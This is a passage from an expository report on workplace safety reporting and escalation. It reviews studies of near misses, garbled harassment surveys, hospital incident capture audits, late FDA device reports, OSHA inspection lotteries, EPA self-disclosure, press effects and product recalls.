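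The wording of a report may affect its triage. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examined when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their finding that people underestimate later danger when they interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur".

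On a severity grid like the one in the first section, this tendency would lower the likelihood score just when a near miss has supplied new evidence. A reporting form could counter it by asking what prevented the harm and whether that safeguard would work again. If a load fell and nobody happened to be standing under it, the screener should score the injury that chance prevented. A severity trigger that bypasses the committee's estimate would also help. These remedies follow from the psychology, but the experiments did not test them on a working committee.

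### Hiding a complaint among false ones

Some people know that a danger is serious but fear what their supervisor will do if they report it. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a way to protect them at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. The company's leaders had sought the collaboration to improve relations with their workers. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two of its plants outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

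Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. In some, the interviewer asked the questions directly and recorded the answers as given. Others used a method the researchers call hard garbling, in which the system kept every "yes" but changed 20 per cent of "no" answers to "yes". The interviewers explained this to workers before asking about harassment.

Imagine that 100 workers take the survey and 10 of them mean to answer "yes". The system changes 18 of the other 90 answers to "yes", so the record contains 28 "yes" answers. A supervisor who obtained the record would know that each "yes" had a 36 per cent chance (10 in 28) of being a real complaint. With direct questions, he would be certain. If only 2 of the 100 workers meant to complain and the system changed the same share of "no" answers, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent. In general, if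 a share *q* of workers mean to answer "yes" and the system changes a share *π* of "no" answers, the chance that a recorded "yes" is real is *q* / (*q* + *π*(1 − *q*)).

The company can still work out how many workers complained. Of the 100 answers, 28 are "yes". Subtracting the 20 per cent garbling rate from 28 per cent and dividing by the remaining 80 per cent gives the true share, 10 per cent. To make these estimates more precise, the researchers fixed the number of automatic complaints at two in every ten records instead of drawing each one independently. This gives workers slightly less protection if the records leak.

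An older technique asks respondents to roll a die in private and say "yes" if it lands on certain numbers, whatever the truth. It fails when frightened people ignore the die and say "no", because if most of them do so, a "yes" again points to a real complaint. Under hard garbling, the system adds the false complaints, so respondents cannot remove them, but they have to trust the interviewers to run it as described. Hard garbling comes from the same line of theory as the random investigations in the intimidation model, and both prevent a supervisor from telling whether someone complained.

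Garbling raised reporting of all three kinds of harassment. All figures in the table come from Boudreau and colleagues. The control group answered direct questions with no added protection, and the last two columns pool several versions of the survey.

| Harassment by line supervisor | Control group | Increase with garbling | Relative increase | Estimated share with garbling | Share the firm's own channels would have detected |
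|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

The three gains are almost the same in percentage points. The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large because few workers reported either when asked directly. The last column may matter more to a company that relies on its complaints desk. It implies that existing channels would have picked up roughly a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment, and a sixth of the physical harassment, that workers disclosed under garbling. These shares may be somewhat too low because they count only workers who admitted the harassment to an interviewer under direct questioning.

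Two other protections had no clear effect across all three kinds of harassment. One was a friendly conversation about family and hobbies before the questions, which may have put some men off. The other was not asking workers for their team or their supervisor's name, which makes a record harder to trace but also prevents the company from learning which teams have a problem.

Workers may have responded to the script's reassurance without understanding the probabilities. The script said the system made it "safe to report an issue", and the workers had on average fewer than seven years of schooling. However, fewer than one in ten got a comprehension question wrong, and garbling still raised reporting by 3.6 to 3.8 points when the researchers counted all of that group's answers as "no". The researchers also directly asked everyone another sensitive question, about supervisors obstructing requests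 for leave. Workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say "yes", which is evidence against a general increase in trust. Boudreau and colleagues still consider the question unsettled, and propose a trial with the same reassuring words but only one automatic complaint in 100.

Among workers surveyed with garbling, 40 per cent of teams had at least one who reported sexual harassment, but a team with one such worker had only an 8 per cent chance of having a second. A company that investigates only after two people complain about the same supervisor would therefore miss most cases. A safety committee that waits for a second report could likewise miss a fault that only one technician works near.

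Garbling is better suited to finding out how a supervisor treats staff than to reporting a faulty valve. A plant could use it to ask technicians whether supervisors have told them to skip tests. A manager could not fairly dismiss a supervisor over one recorded "yes", because it may have been recorded automatically. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as training, a closer annual review or moving the worker to another team.

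### Whether anyone acts on the answer

In the Bangladeshi experiment, the only consequence of a complaint was to change a total that the researchers gave to executives. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers also suggested policies to senior management. They thought dismissing every offending supervisor would be very costly and that changing supervisors' behaviour might cost less. The experiment measured what workers reported but did not follow what the executives decided.

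Workers might report differently if complaints had consequences. A supervisor who could face retraining or lose a promotion has more reason to retaliate, and a worker who wants the supervisor's job has more reason to invent a complaint. Under the underlying theory, a company should first make reports noisy enough for workers to come forward, then increase enforcement while keeping the noise constant. Boudreau and colleagues regard their experiment as the first step and leave the second to future research. The gains in the table may therefore not carry over to a company that acts on complaints.

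Some of the same researchers have also run a trial that followed workers for longer, described in Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being*. Working with a Bangladeshi workers' helpline, they assigned whole factories at random and surveyed workers repeatedly over 12 months. Unlike a single phone call, repeated surveys could detect a lasting change in working conditions.

To test escalation directly, a researcher would have to vary the outside pressure on executives after a warning arrives. For example, companies could give executives reports of comparable, verified defects and tell a random half that a regulator would see the file. If both halves repaired the defects equally often, the expectation that a regulator would see the file would have made little difference. Few companies would volunteer, because the study would create a dated record of every defect they knew about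 and did not repair. Randomly assigned workplace inspections come closer to this test because they change the outside pressure on a company without changing what its staff have reported.

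## What reporting records show about missed and late reports

Researchers can estimate how many hazards staff leave out of a safety log by counting how many events from a second record also appear in the log. US government auditors have done this twice for hospitals, using patients' medical charts as the second record.

### Patient charts against hospital logs

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, must track errors and harm, analyse the causes and act on them. Federal rules do not specify how hospitals should do this or which harm counts. Hospitals rely heavily on incident reporting systems, in which nurses and other staff write up what went wrong.

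The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) measured how much harm hospital incident reporting systems missed. Its report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. A first screening for new diagnoses since admission, readmissions within 30 days and other signs of harm picked out 420 cases. Doctors read the records of those cases and identified 302 harmful events. HHS OIG then described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or about 14 per cent.

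All 189 hospitals that answered had an incident reporting system, but staff reported only 14 per cent of the harm that doctors found in patients' charts. They did no better with the worst events, reporting only 2 of the 18 that caused permanent disability or death. The true overall rate may be somewhat higher than 14 per cent, because the auditors asked for the reports about two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost reports or withheld them for fear of liability. But both counts leave out any harm that nobody noted in a chart.

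The auditors repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The table covers both audits and adds details of the second from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
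| Systems that counted | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

Hospitals missed about half of the events in the later audit, and the auditors could not establish what had happened to another 16 per cent. The delay may partly explain those unresolved cases, since hospitals were answering in 2023 about patients who had gone home in 2018.

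The fall in missed events from 86 to 49 per cent is weak evidence that staff report more, although the auditors say it suggests an improvement. In the first audit, nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports. In the second, hospitals most often found the events by reviewing medical records (54 per cent) or through real-time patient monitoring (40 per cent). A hospital could have caught a larger share of events by paying someone to read charts and installing automatic alerts, even if its nurses filed no more reports than before.

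### After the hospital knew

Hospitals investigated a smaller share of captured events in the later audit, but their investigations led to changes more often, in 11 of 17 cases compared with 5 of 28 in the earlier audit. The numbers are small, and the audits may have defined changes differently. The earlier audit counted changes to policy or practice, while the later one included staff training and closer monitoring. Hospitals that chose not to investigate told the auditors that the harm was not preventable, that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or that it was a known complication.

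Mark Graban, a hospital management consultant, doubts that training fixes much. In Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), he describes a laboratory that lost three tissue specimens in one day. The hospital's first analysis concluded that the technologist needed retraining. The laboratory's director looked again and found short staffing, an artificial deadline and no set way for the team to report that it was shorthanded. An auditor who checked only whether an investigation led to action would have counted the retraining as a success.

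Hospitals often failed to report captured events to outside bodies when the law required it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) finds that 15 of the 94 events met a reporting requirement of a state or of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, and that hospitals had reported 5 of them. The events they failed to report to states included two that caused permanent harm and two that contributed to deaths. In one of the fatal cases, the patient had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue.

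Some of the ten omissions may be record-keeping failures, because the auditors counted "don't know" as not reported. Others came from misreading the rules. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the auditors' doctors found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

Hospitals reported 33 per cent of the events they had a legal duty to report, compared with 9 per cent (7 of 79) of the events they had no duty to report. The 9 per cent excludes reports to patient safety organisations, which the law keeps confidential. A legal duty may increase reporting, but the events it covers also tend to be more serious, so hospitals might have reported more of them anyway.

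Inspectors put little pressure on hospitals to find more of the harm. In 2012, the private bodies that accredit most US hospitals told the auditors that they looked at how a hospital used information about harm, but would examine how it collected that information only if they saw signs of a problem. In 2025, the auditors recommended that CMS make sure inspectors prioritize the rule on tracking and preventing harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG lists the recommendation as closed without implementation on 19 November 2025.

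### Why staff did not report

Most of the missing reports seem to concern harm that staff did not think of as reportable. In the 2012 audit, hospital administrators classed 62 per cent of all events this way. They thought staff had seen no obvious error, had expected the outcome as a side effect, or had grown used to a common problem. Staff reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, a common cause of harm, but reported every patient fall. Hospitals had often made falls a focus of their safety work, which suggests that staff report more reliably when told exactly what to look for.

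Staff missed another 25 per cent of events, although they usually reported events of those kinds. Administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report. HHS OIG calculates that reporting all of these events would have raised the capture rate to only 38 per cent. Capturing the rest would have required a wider idea of what counts as harm.

Definitions were still the main problem in the later audit. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that, according to the hospitals, staff did not consider 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm, could not separate another 20 per cent from the patient's illness, and did not capture 16 per cent because doing so was not standard practice. (Fierce Healthcare gives the last figure as 18 per cent.) These reasons fit the sociologists' account of disasters, in which people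 stop noticing what they see every day, better than the economists' account, in which a manager works out the cost of a repair and decides against it. But hospital managers help to write the definitions, and narrow ones save the hospital work.

Staff may also recognise harm and keep quiet. Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin, whose research Graban cites, attributes silence at work mainly to fear of punishment or blame and to futility, the belief that reporting will change nothing. Graban thinks the hospital findings point mostly to futility, because hospitals investigated so few events that staff could reasonably conclude that reporting was a waste of effort.

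The auditors asked hospitals why individual nurses and doctors had not reported, so the audits cannot settle this. An administrator may not know that a nurse was afraid of her supervisor, and if he does know, he has good reason not to tell a federal auditor. Surveys of health workers show a gap between what they see and what they report. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools studies of problems with medical devices. About 45 per cent of health professionals had come across such a problem, but only 17 per cent had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of studies, and results varied widely, so they give only a rough idea of the gap and do not show why problems go unreported.

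A hospital could test the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. If staff are afraid, making complaints harder to attribute to them should increase reporting, as garbling did in Bangladesh. If staff think reporting is pointless, that protection should have little effect, and telling each reporter what the hospital did about their last report should increase reporting more.

### Device reports that arrive after the deadline

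Each report that a device maker sends to FDA should include the date the company learned of the event. Researchers can compare this with the date FDA received the report to see whether the company met the usual 30-day deadline. A US team did this for reports received between September 2019 and December 2022. Their study, in the medical journal *The BMJ*, covered 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers. The counts below come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

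| Time from company's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release opens with "over 1.2 million" reports that missed the deadline, but that total includes all reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) quotes a more careful description, that nearly a third of reports were "not demonstrably submitted" by the deadline. About 600,000 reports, or 16 per cent of those with usable dates, were definitely late by the companies' own dates. Two-thirds of these late reports came more than six months after the company learned of the event. Delays that long are hard to justify by the need to confirm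 what happened, which might take a few extra weeks.

Companies filed about 7 per cent of death reports late, compared with 13 per cent of injury reports and 14 per cent of malfunction reports. But late reports were more common for riskier devices. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 per cent of those for the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9 per cent for the lowest.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. MedTech Dive reported that the companies with the most late reports included BD, Medtronic and Abbott, and that the devices included infusion pumps and glucose monitors. A company with millions of devices in use will file many reports, so a large number of late ones does not prove that it is late unusually often. Still, FDA could address much of the problem by pressing a few companies, and the researchers suggested that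 more active enforcement could deter late reporting.

A BD spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company's reports in the study were based on observations from a March 2020 inspection. If so, outside pressure brought old events into FDA's database, and BD's record looks worse because it reported them. The study can measure delay only for events that companies eventually reported, so a company that never went back through its files would have fewer late reports, and one that hid every event would have none.

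The count of late reports depends on dates that the companies supply. If a company enters the date its complaints department finished triage instead of the date an employee first learned of the event, a late report can appear to be on time. The researchers could not determine why reports were late or what harm the delays caused, and they acknowledge that companies may have misreported dates.

### Busy hotlines and later lawsuits

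If staff don't report most of what happens, a company with few reports may be hearing about less than its rivals. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined this possibility using data from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. The reports covered accounting, harassment, business integrity, theft and workplace safety. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarises what happened to companies that used these systems more.

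Stubben and Welch found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of internal reporting systems was associated with 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 8.9 per cent less paid in settlements. Over the next three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. If use follows a bell curve, an increase of that size would move an average company to about the top sixth. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* describes a later version of the study, which covered nearly two million reports from about 1,000 companies and also linked greater use to fewer government fines.

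Companies that received more hotline reports did not face more lawsuits, which suggests that a high count does not mainly mean more wrongdoing. Stubben and Welch conclude that managers learn about problems from these reports early enough to deal with them. Staff who trust the hotline will report problems that staff elsewhere would keep to themselves.

Good management could also produce this pattern even if the hotline had no effect. Companies that used their hotlines more tended to be more profitable and better governed, and such companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. The study therefore does not show that a badly run company would face fewer lawsuits if it got its staff to report more. It also does not show that managers act on reports without outside pressure, since they may do so to avoid being sued.

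Companies also reviewed reports about accounting, retaliation or the involvement of managers more often than complaints about personnel matters, according to Audit Analytics. Even so, MiMedx sued two employees who told company officials in November 2016 about "channel stuffing", in which a company inflates its sales by shipping customers more than they need. MiMedx denied the allegations, but an internal investigation later found misconduct and concluded that the company had to restate its accounts.

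### Reading a rising count

Ten of the administrators interviewed for the 2012 hospital audit said their data could be hard to interpret, because more reports of an event might mean that it happened more often or that staff had become better at reporting it. A change in the counting rule can also make the data hard to interpret.

Suppose mechanics at an airline's maintenance base file 200 hazard reports one year and 300 the next. Each year, an independent inspector re-examines a random tenth of the base's jobs, lists the hazards and checks the reporting log for each one. In the first year, the inspector finds 100 hazards, 20 of which mechanics had reported. The second year's results depend on why the number of reports rose.

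| Why reports rose from 200 to 300 | Hazards the inspector finds | Already in the log | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base became more dangerous | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Mechanics trusted the channel more | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| The base began counting untidy tool racks | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The inspector uses the first year's definition of a hazard throughout, so untidy tool racks do not count. The capture rate rises only if mechanics trust the channel more. It is 20 per cent whether the base becomes more dangerous or changes the rule, so the airline also needs the number of hazards found to tell those two cases apart. It can get both figures from one audit.

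More hazards and greater trust can also raise the number of reports together. Under a fixed rule, the number of reports equals the number of hazards multiplied by the capture rate. If hazards rose by a quarter, from 1,000 to 1,250, and the capture rate was 24 per cent, there would also be 300 reports. Managers who credited the whole increase to trust would overlook the 250 extra hazards.

An airline that cannot afford the audit can at least recount both years' reports under the old rule. It can then check an outcome that is hard to leave out of the records, such as in-flight engine failures. If reports rise and engine failures do not, greater trust becomes a more likely explanation, though these failures are so rare that a real change might take years to show.

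Counts can also jump when a company works through old files, as BD's explanation of its late reports suggests. Sorting reports by event date instead of filing date would spread such a jump over the years when the events happened. This check is needed for a complaint backlog like the one at Philips. The rise in staff reports at Boeing could have any of the three causes in the table.

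## What changes when inspectors or the press arrive or leave

Outside pressure is easiest to study when it changes for reasons unrelated to a company's safety, such as when a regulator randomly selects companies to inspect or a local newspaper goes bankrupt. Researchers can then compare companies that came under more pressure with similar ones that did not. However, they can rarely observe internal reporting channels directly. In some studies, they see a company disclose or reverse something it knew about. In others, they see only the number of injuries or violations, which can fall even if no manager reads a report from staff.

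### Inspections by lottery

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress that June, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The team found no sign that inspections hurt sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or firms' survival.

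The same three researchers later studied a much larger lottery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, runs an inspection programme for workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate, and it uses a lottery to decide which of many such workplaces to visit in a given year. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those that OSHA drew had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those it did not, averaged over the year of the draw and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong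 evidence".

The 3 per cent figure understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the workplaces they drew. Adjusting for this gives a reduction of 4 per cent, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Without a visit, an average workplace in the programme would therefore have had about 20 such injuries over the four years. If the estimate is right, OSHA spent about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented, at roughly $3,400 per inspection. Inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the workplaces that had not been drawn at some point in the next three years. A crude correction for both problems gives a little over 5 per cent, but the visits to undrawn workplaces mostly came later, so this figure is only a rough guide.

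The federal trial deserves more weight than the Californian one on the size of the effect, because it was about 16 times as large and the researchers publicly registered their analysis in advance. The two results need not conflict, since the programmes chose workplaces differently and the federal trial counted only injuries that led to time off.

Both studies had to rely on recorded injuries, and an inspection may change how injuries are recorded as well as how dangerous the work is. A manager who dreads another visit might discourage workers from making claims, which would make the workplace look safer. An inspector might also make a company record injuries more completely, which could hide a real improvement. Choosing workplaces to inspect at random does not solve this, because the inspection itself can alter the records.

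The lotteries also compare firms that were inspected with firms that were not but still faced a chance of inspection. In the valve example from the theory section, a 20 per cent chance of inspection was enough to make the firm replace the valve. If every firm in a lottery reasoned that way, they would all make the repair before the draw, and the trial would find that inspections had no effect even though the fear of them had caused every repair. A small effect in a trial like this is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the inspectors disappeared.

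The two studies also did not record what staff had already reported. The injury count would change in the same way whether an inspector spotted an unguarded saw or asked why a complaint about it had sat in a queue for three years. Only the second case would show that the company was failing to act on reports made through its own channel.

### Companies that turn themselves in

Disclosure to a regulator is closer to escalation, because somebody in the company must find a violation and somebody with authority must decide to tell an outsider. The EPA has a policy that reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. Nearly 3,500 facilities did so under the policy between 1997 and 2003, enough for researchers to study what prompted them.

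Fear of being caught seems to have been one reason facilities disclosed violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel 2008, written with Jodi Short) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them, or if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short 2007) lists inspections, enforcement actions and industry-wide campaigns among these measures. In one campaign, EPA wrote to small steel mills offering them "a unique opportunity" to put things right before it and the states stepped up inspections.

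However, unless a lottery picks the targets, inspectors tend to visit facilities they suspect, and facilities with many violations also have more to disclose. This could explain some of the link between inspections and disclosures, even if no manager disclosed anything because of a visit.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (2006) reached the opposite conclusion about the same policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used the policy but that regulators had found breaking an environmental law in the same period. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, and suggested that agencies such as EPA could do relatively little to encourage it.

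The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. In an invented example, 2,000 companies have violations, and inspectors regularly visit half of them. Visits double the rate of disclosure, so 100 of the visited companies disclose their violations and 50 of the others do. Inspectors then catch half of the remaining visited companies (450) and a tenth of the remaining others (95). Regularly visited companies make up 67 per cent of those that disclosed but 83 per cent of those that were caught. A researcher who compared these two groups would wrongly conclude that visits discourage disclosure.

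The example shows that the design can hide an effect, though it may not have done so here. But Toffel and Short cite a 2005 study by Stretesky and Gabriel that also compared disclosers with companies regulators had caught, and it found more disclosure in industries and regions that inspectors visited more often. On balance, the evidence suggests that inspections have some effect on disclosure, although none of these studies assigned inspections at random.

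According to *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, companies were more likely to use the policy to disclose violations of reporting rules, such as a missing form, than more serious breaches of emission limits or permits. Large companies used it more than small ones. The tendency to disclose minor violations may be partly due to the policy's exclusion of serious harm, but *Big Field, Small Potatoes* also suggested, as Toffel and Short summarise it, that companies withheld significant violations because they had more to lose than gain by disclosing them. Since most disclosures were of paperwork errors, a regulator that only counted them might overestimate how often companies reported their worst findings.

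### After the confession

Toffel and Short also found that regulators inspected facilities subject to the Clean Air Act less after the facilities disclosed, especially those with good past records. The facilities' compliance records also improved.

Those two findings are hard to separate. If inspectors find one violation per visit and make half as many visits, the facility's record will show half as many violations even if nothing at the site has changed. Toffel's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a later version, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves also had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Fewer visits alone would not reduce that number, because an accidental release can happen whether or not an inspector is due. But the facilities chose to take part, and those already planning to improve may have been the most eager to sign up.

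Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which facilities kept their commitments to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if they were under heavy regulatory surveillance, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor past records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

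This result separates the effects of surveillance and threats, which often arrive together. Surveillance makes it harder for a company to promise an audit and then not do one. A threat may get a reluctant company to promise an audit, but the promise can then serve mainly to make the threat go away. Another possible explanation is that the companies that promised unprompted were better run, in which case removing the threat from the others would not have made them keep their word. In either case, voluntary commitments seem least reliable from the companies least likely to act on an internal finding.

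### A fine in the local paper

In 2009, OSHA began requiring a press release for any case with a fine of at least $40,000, which it sent to local news outlets and trade publications (Safety+Health, *‘Regulation by Shaming’*). Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cut-off to estimate the effect of the publicity. Inspectors had probably found similar faults at an employer fined $41,000 and one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. Comparing what happened around the two employers separates the effect of the press release from the effect of the inspection.

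Other companies within about three miles of an employer named in an OSHA press release had 73 per cent fewer violations afterwards, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Other research had found that a typical inspection cuts violations at later inspections of the same site by 48 per cent. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release, because a release reaches many workplaces at once. An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), calls this effect on other firms "general deterrence", to distinguish it from any effect on the named firm.

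The main difficulty is that researchers learn about a workplace's violations only if an inspector goes there, and a press release may change where inspectors go. The online appendix to Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* analyses this problem formally, but an invented example can also illustrate it. Ten workplaces near a fined employer have four violations each, and another ten have none. Before the press release, inspectors visit five of each and record an average of two violations per visit. Afterwards they visit two workplaces with violations and eight without, and the average drops to 0.8. Recorded violations have fallen by 60 per cent even though no workplace has fixed any.

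The bias could also be in the opposite direction if news of the fine led workers at the worst sites to complain, because inspectors would then see more bad workplaces than before and underestimate the improvement. Johnson found fewer occupational injuries as well as fewer violations, which makes it harder to attribute the whole result to a change in which workplaces inspectors visited.

The neighbouring employers had no inspector to tell them what was wrong with their own sites, so to improve, they must have already known about some of the faults or been able to find them once they looked. This suggests that many employers were able to find hazards but lacked a reason to look for them or to pay for the repairs. It doesn't prove that earlier warnings had gone unread, because a press release about a similar business could have served as a checklist.

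Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved compliance to avoid costly responses from their own workers. The American Economic Association reports that companies made changes only if they faced a threat of union action, and that local news coverage strengthened the effect. Publicity therefore seems to have worked by giving workers something to bargain with. Where workers have little power over their employer, the same press release might achieve very little.

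### When reporters leave, and when they arrive

In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) tested whether press attention restrains companies by studying US facilities owned by listed companies. After a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15 per cent. Penalties may have risen much more than violations because the violations became more serious.

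Newspapers often close where the local economy is failing, and a factory in such a place may break rules because it is short of money. Heese and his colleagues checked for this and concluded that economic conditions did not explain the result. Their estimate is probably too low, because regulators sometimes learn of violations from the press, so a closure that leads to more violations might also cause regulators to miss some of them.

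The rise of 1.1 per cent is much smaller than Johnson's fall of 73 per cent, but the events were very different. Nearby employers learn from a press release that OSHA has just fined and named a similar employer. A newspaper's closure reduces the general chance of coverage, but television stations and other papers may still cover the town, and managers may not notice the change for some time. Together, the studies suggest that recent publicity about a specific employer matters far more than the general chance of press coverage.

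Neither study can show managers changing their minds about something they had already decided. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) comes closer. It examines abuses of shareholders at Russian companies between 1999 and 2002. The people in control committed these abuses deliberately, so a misunderstood warning can't explain them. An investment fund lobbied the British and American press to cover the abuses. Coverage in those papers made an abuse more likely to be reversed, partly by damaging the company's reputation abroad and partly by pushing Russian regulators to act.

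Journalists may prefer to cover abuses that are already likely to be reversed, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, the researchers predicted coverage from the shares the fund held at the start of the period, before the abuses occurred. The fund had a reason to publicise abuses at companies it partly owned, whether or not those abuses were likely to be reversed. The method works only if the fund's ownership affected the outcome only through press coverage, but a fund can also put pressure on a company in private.

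The Russian study is the strongest evidence here that outside attention can make people act on what they already know. It is weaker evidence about safety reports, because a company that has diluted its shareholders can usually undo the deal once it decides to, while an engineer with a hot bearing still has to find out what is wrong with it.

### Who starts the recall

Product recalls let researchers see a correction directly, and often who started it. A carmaker may recall a model on its own initiative or only after the regulator steps in. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, compared what US carmakers learned from the two kinds of recall, measuring learning by whether a company later had fewer involuntary recalls. They found that voluntary recalls led to a larger reduction than involuntary ones. They attribute the difference at least partly to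 shallower learning when somebody else forces the recall.

This is the best evidence against relying on outside pressure alone. An engineer who starts a recall has usually asked why the part failed, but one who receives a recall order may just replace the part to satisfy the regulator and carry the same design habits into the next model.

The result has other possible explanations. Carmakers that choose to recall early may already have better engineers. The measures also overlap, because a company that voluntarily recalls more of its faulty cars leaves fewer for the regulator to force it to recall, even if its designs are no better. And a recall counts as voluntary if the company acts before the regulator orders it to. A carmaker that expects an order soon has good reason to act first, so some voluntary recalls may owe much to outside pressure.

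Investors can discourage a company from recalling a product early. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, studied consumer products and found that proactive recalls hurt a company's share price more than passive ones did. They suggest that investors read an early recall as a sign of large losses to come. Companies may also act early mainly on their worst defects, in which case investors are reacting to the severity of the defect rather than the timing of the recall.

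A carmaker with a recall ready to announce has a financial reason to wait until a rival announces one first. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, examined more than 3,000 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73 per cent came in clusters. The fall in share price was up to 67 per cent larger for the company that led a cluster than for those that followed.

That would be a delay after escalation had already worked, since senior people would know about the defect and be choosing when to announce the recall. But clusters don't prove that anyone waited. Carmakers share suppliers, so one faulty part can cause several recalls in the same month. Recalls average more than one a week, so some would fall close together by chance. A rival's recall may also lead engineers to check a part they had not worried about. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would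 need to know when each company decided that its cars were defective, and that date is usually in its internal files.

### When penalties keep people quiet

Pressure can also reduce the number of reports that reach a company or a regulator. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported. Reports to its air traffic control service rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900 in the first year afterwards, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an aviation safety group.

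Nearly all of the increase in reports must have come from controllers who had previously kept quiet, because flying in Denmark cannot have become 60 times more dangerous in a year. The new law removed the penalty for mistakes, but it also required controllers to report and allowed punishment for those who didn't, so they were still under outside pressure.

Reporting a problem also does not mean that it gets fixed, and the benefits of such reporting schemes have been tested less than their reputation suggests. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by government auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to measure the overall effectiveness of their own scheme for pilots, which waives some penalties.

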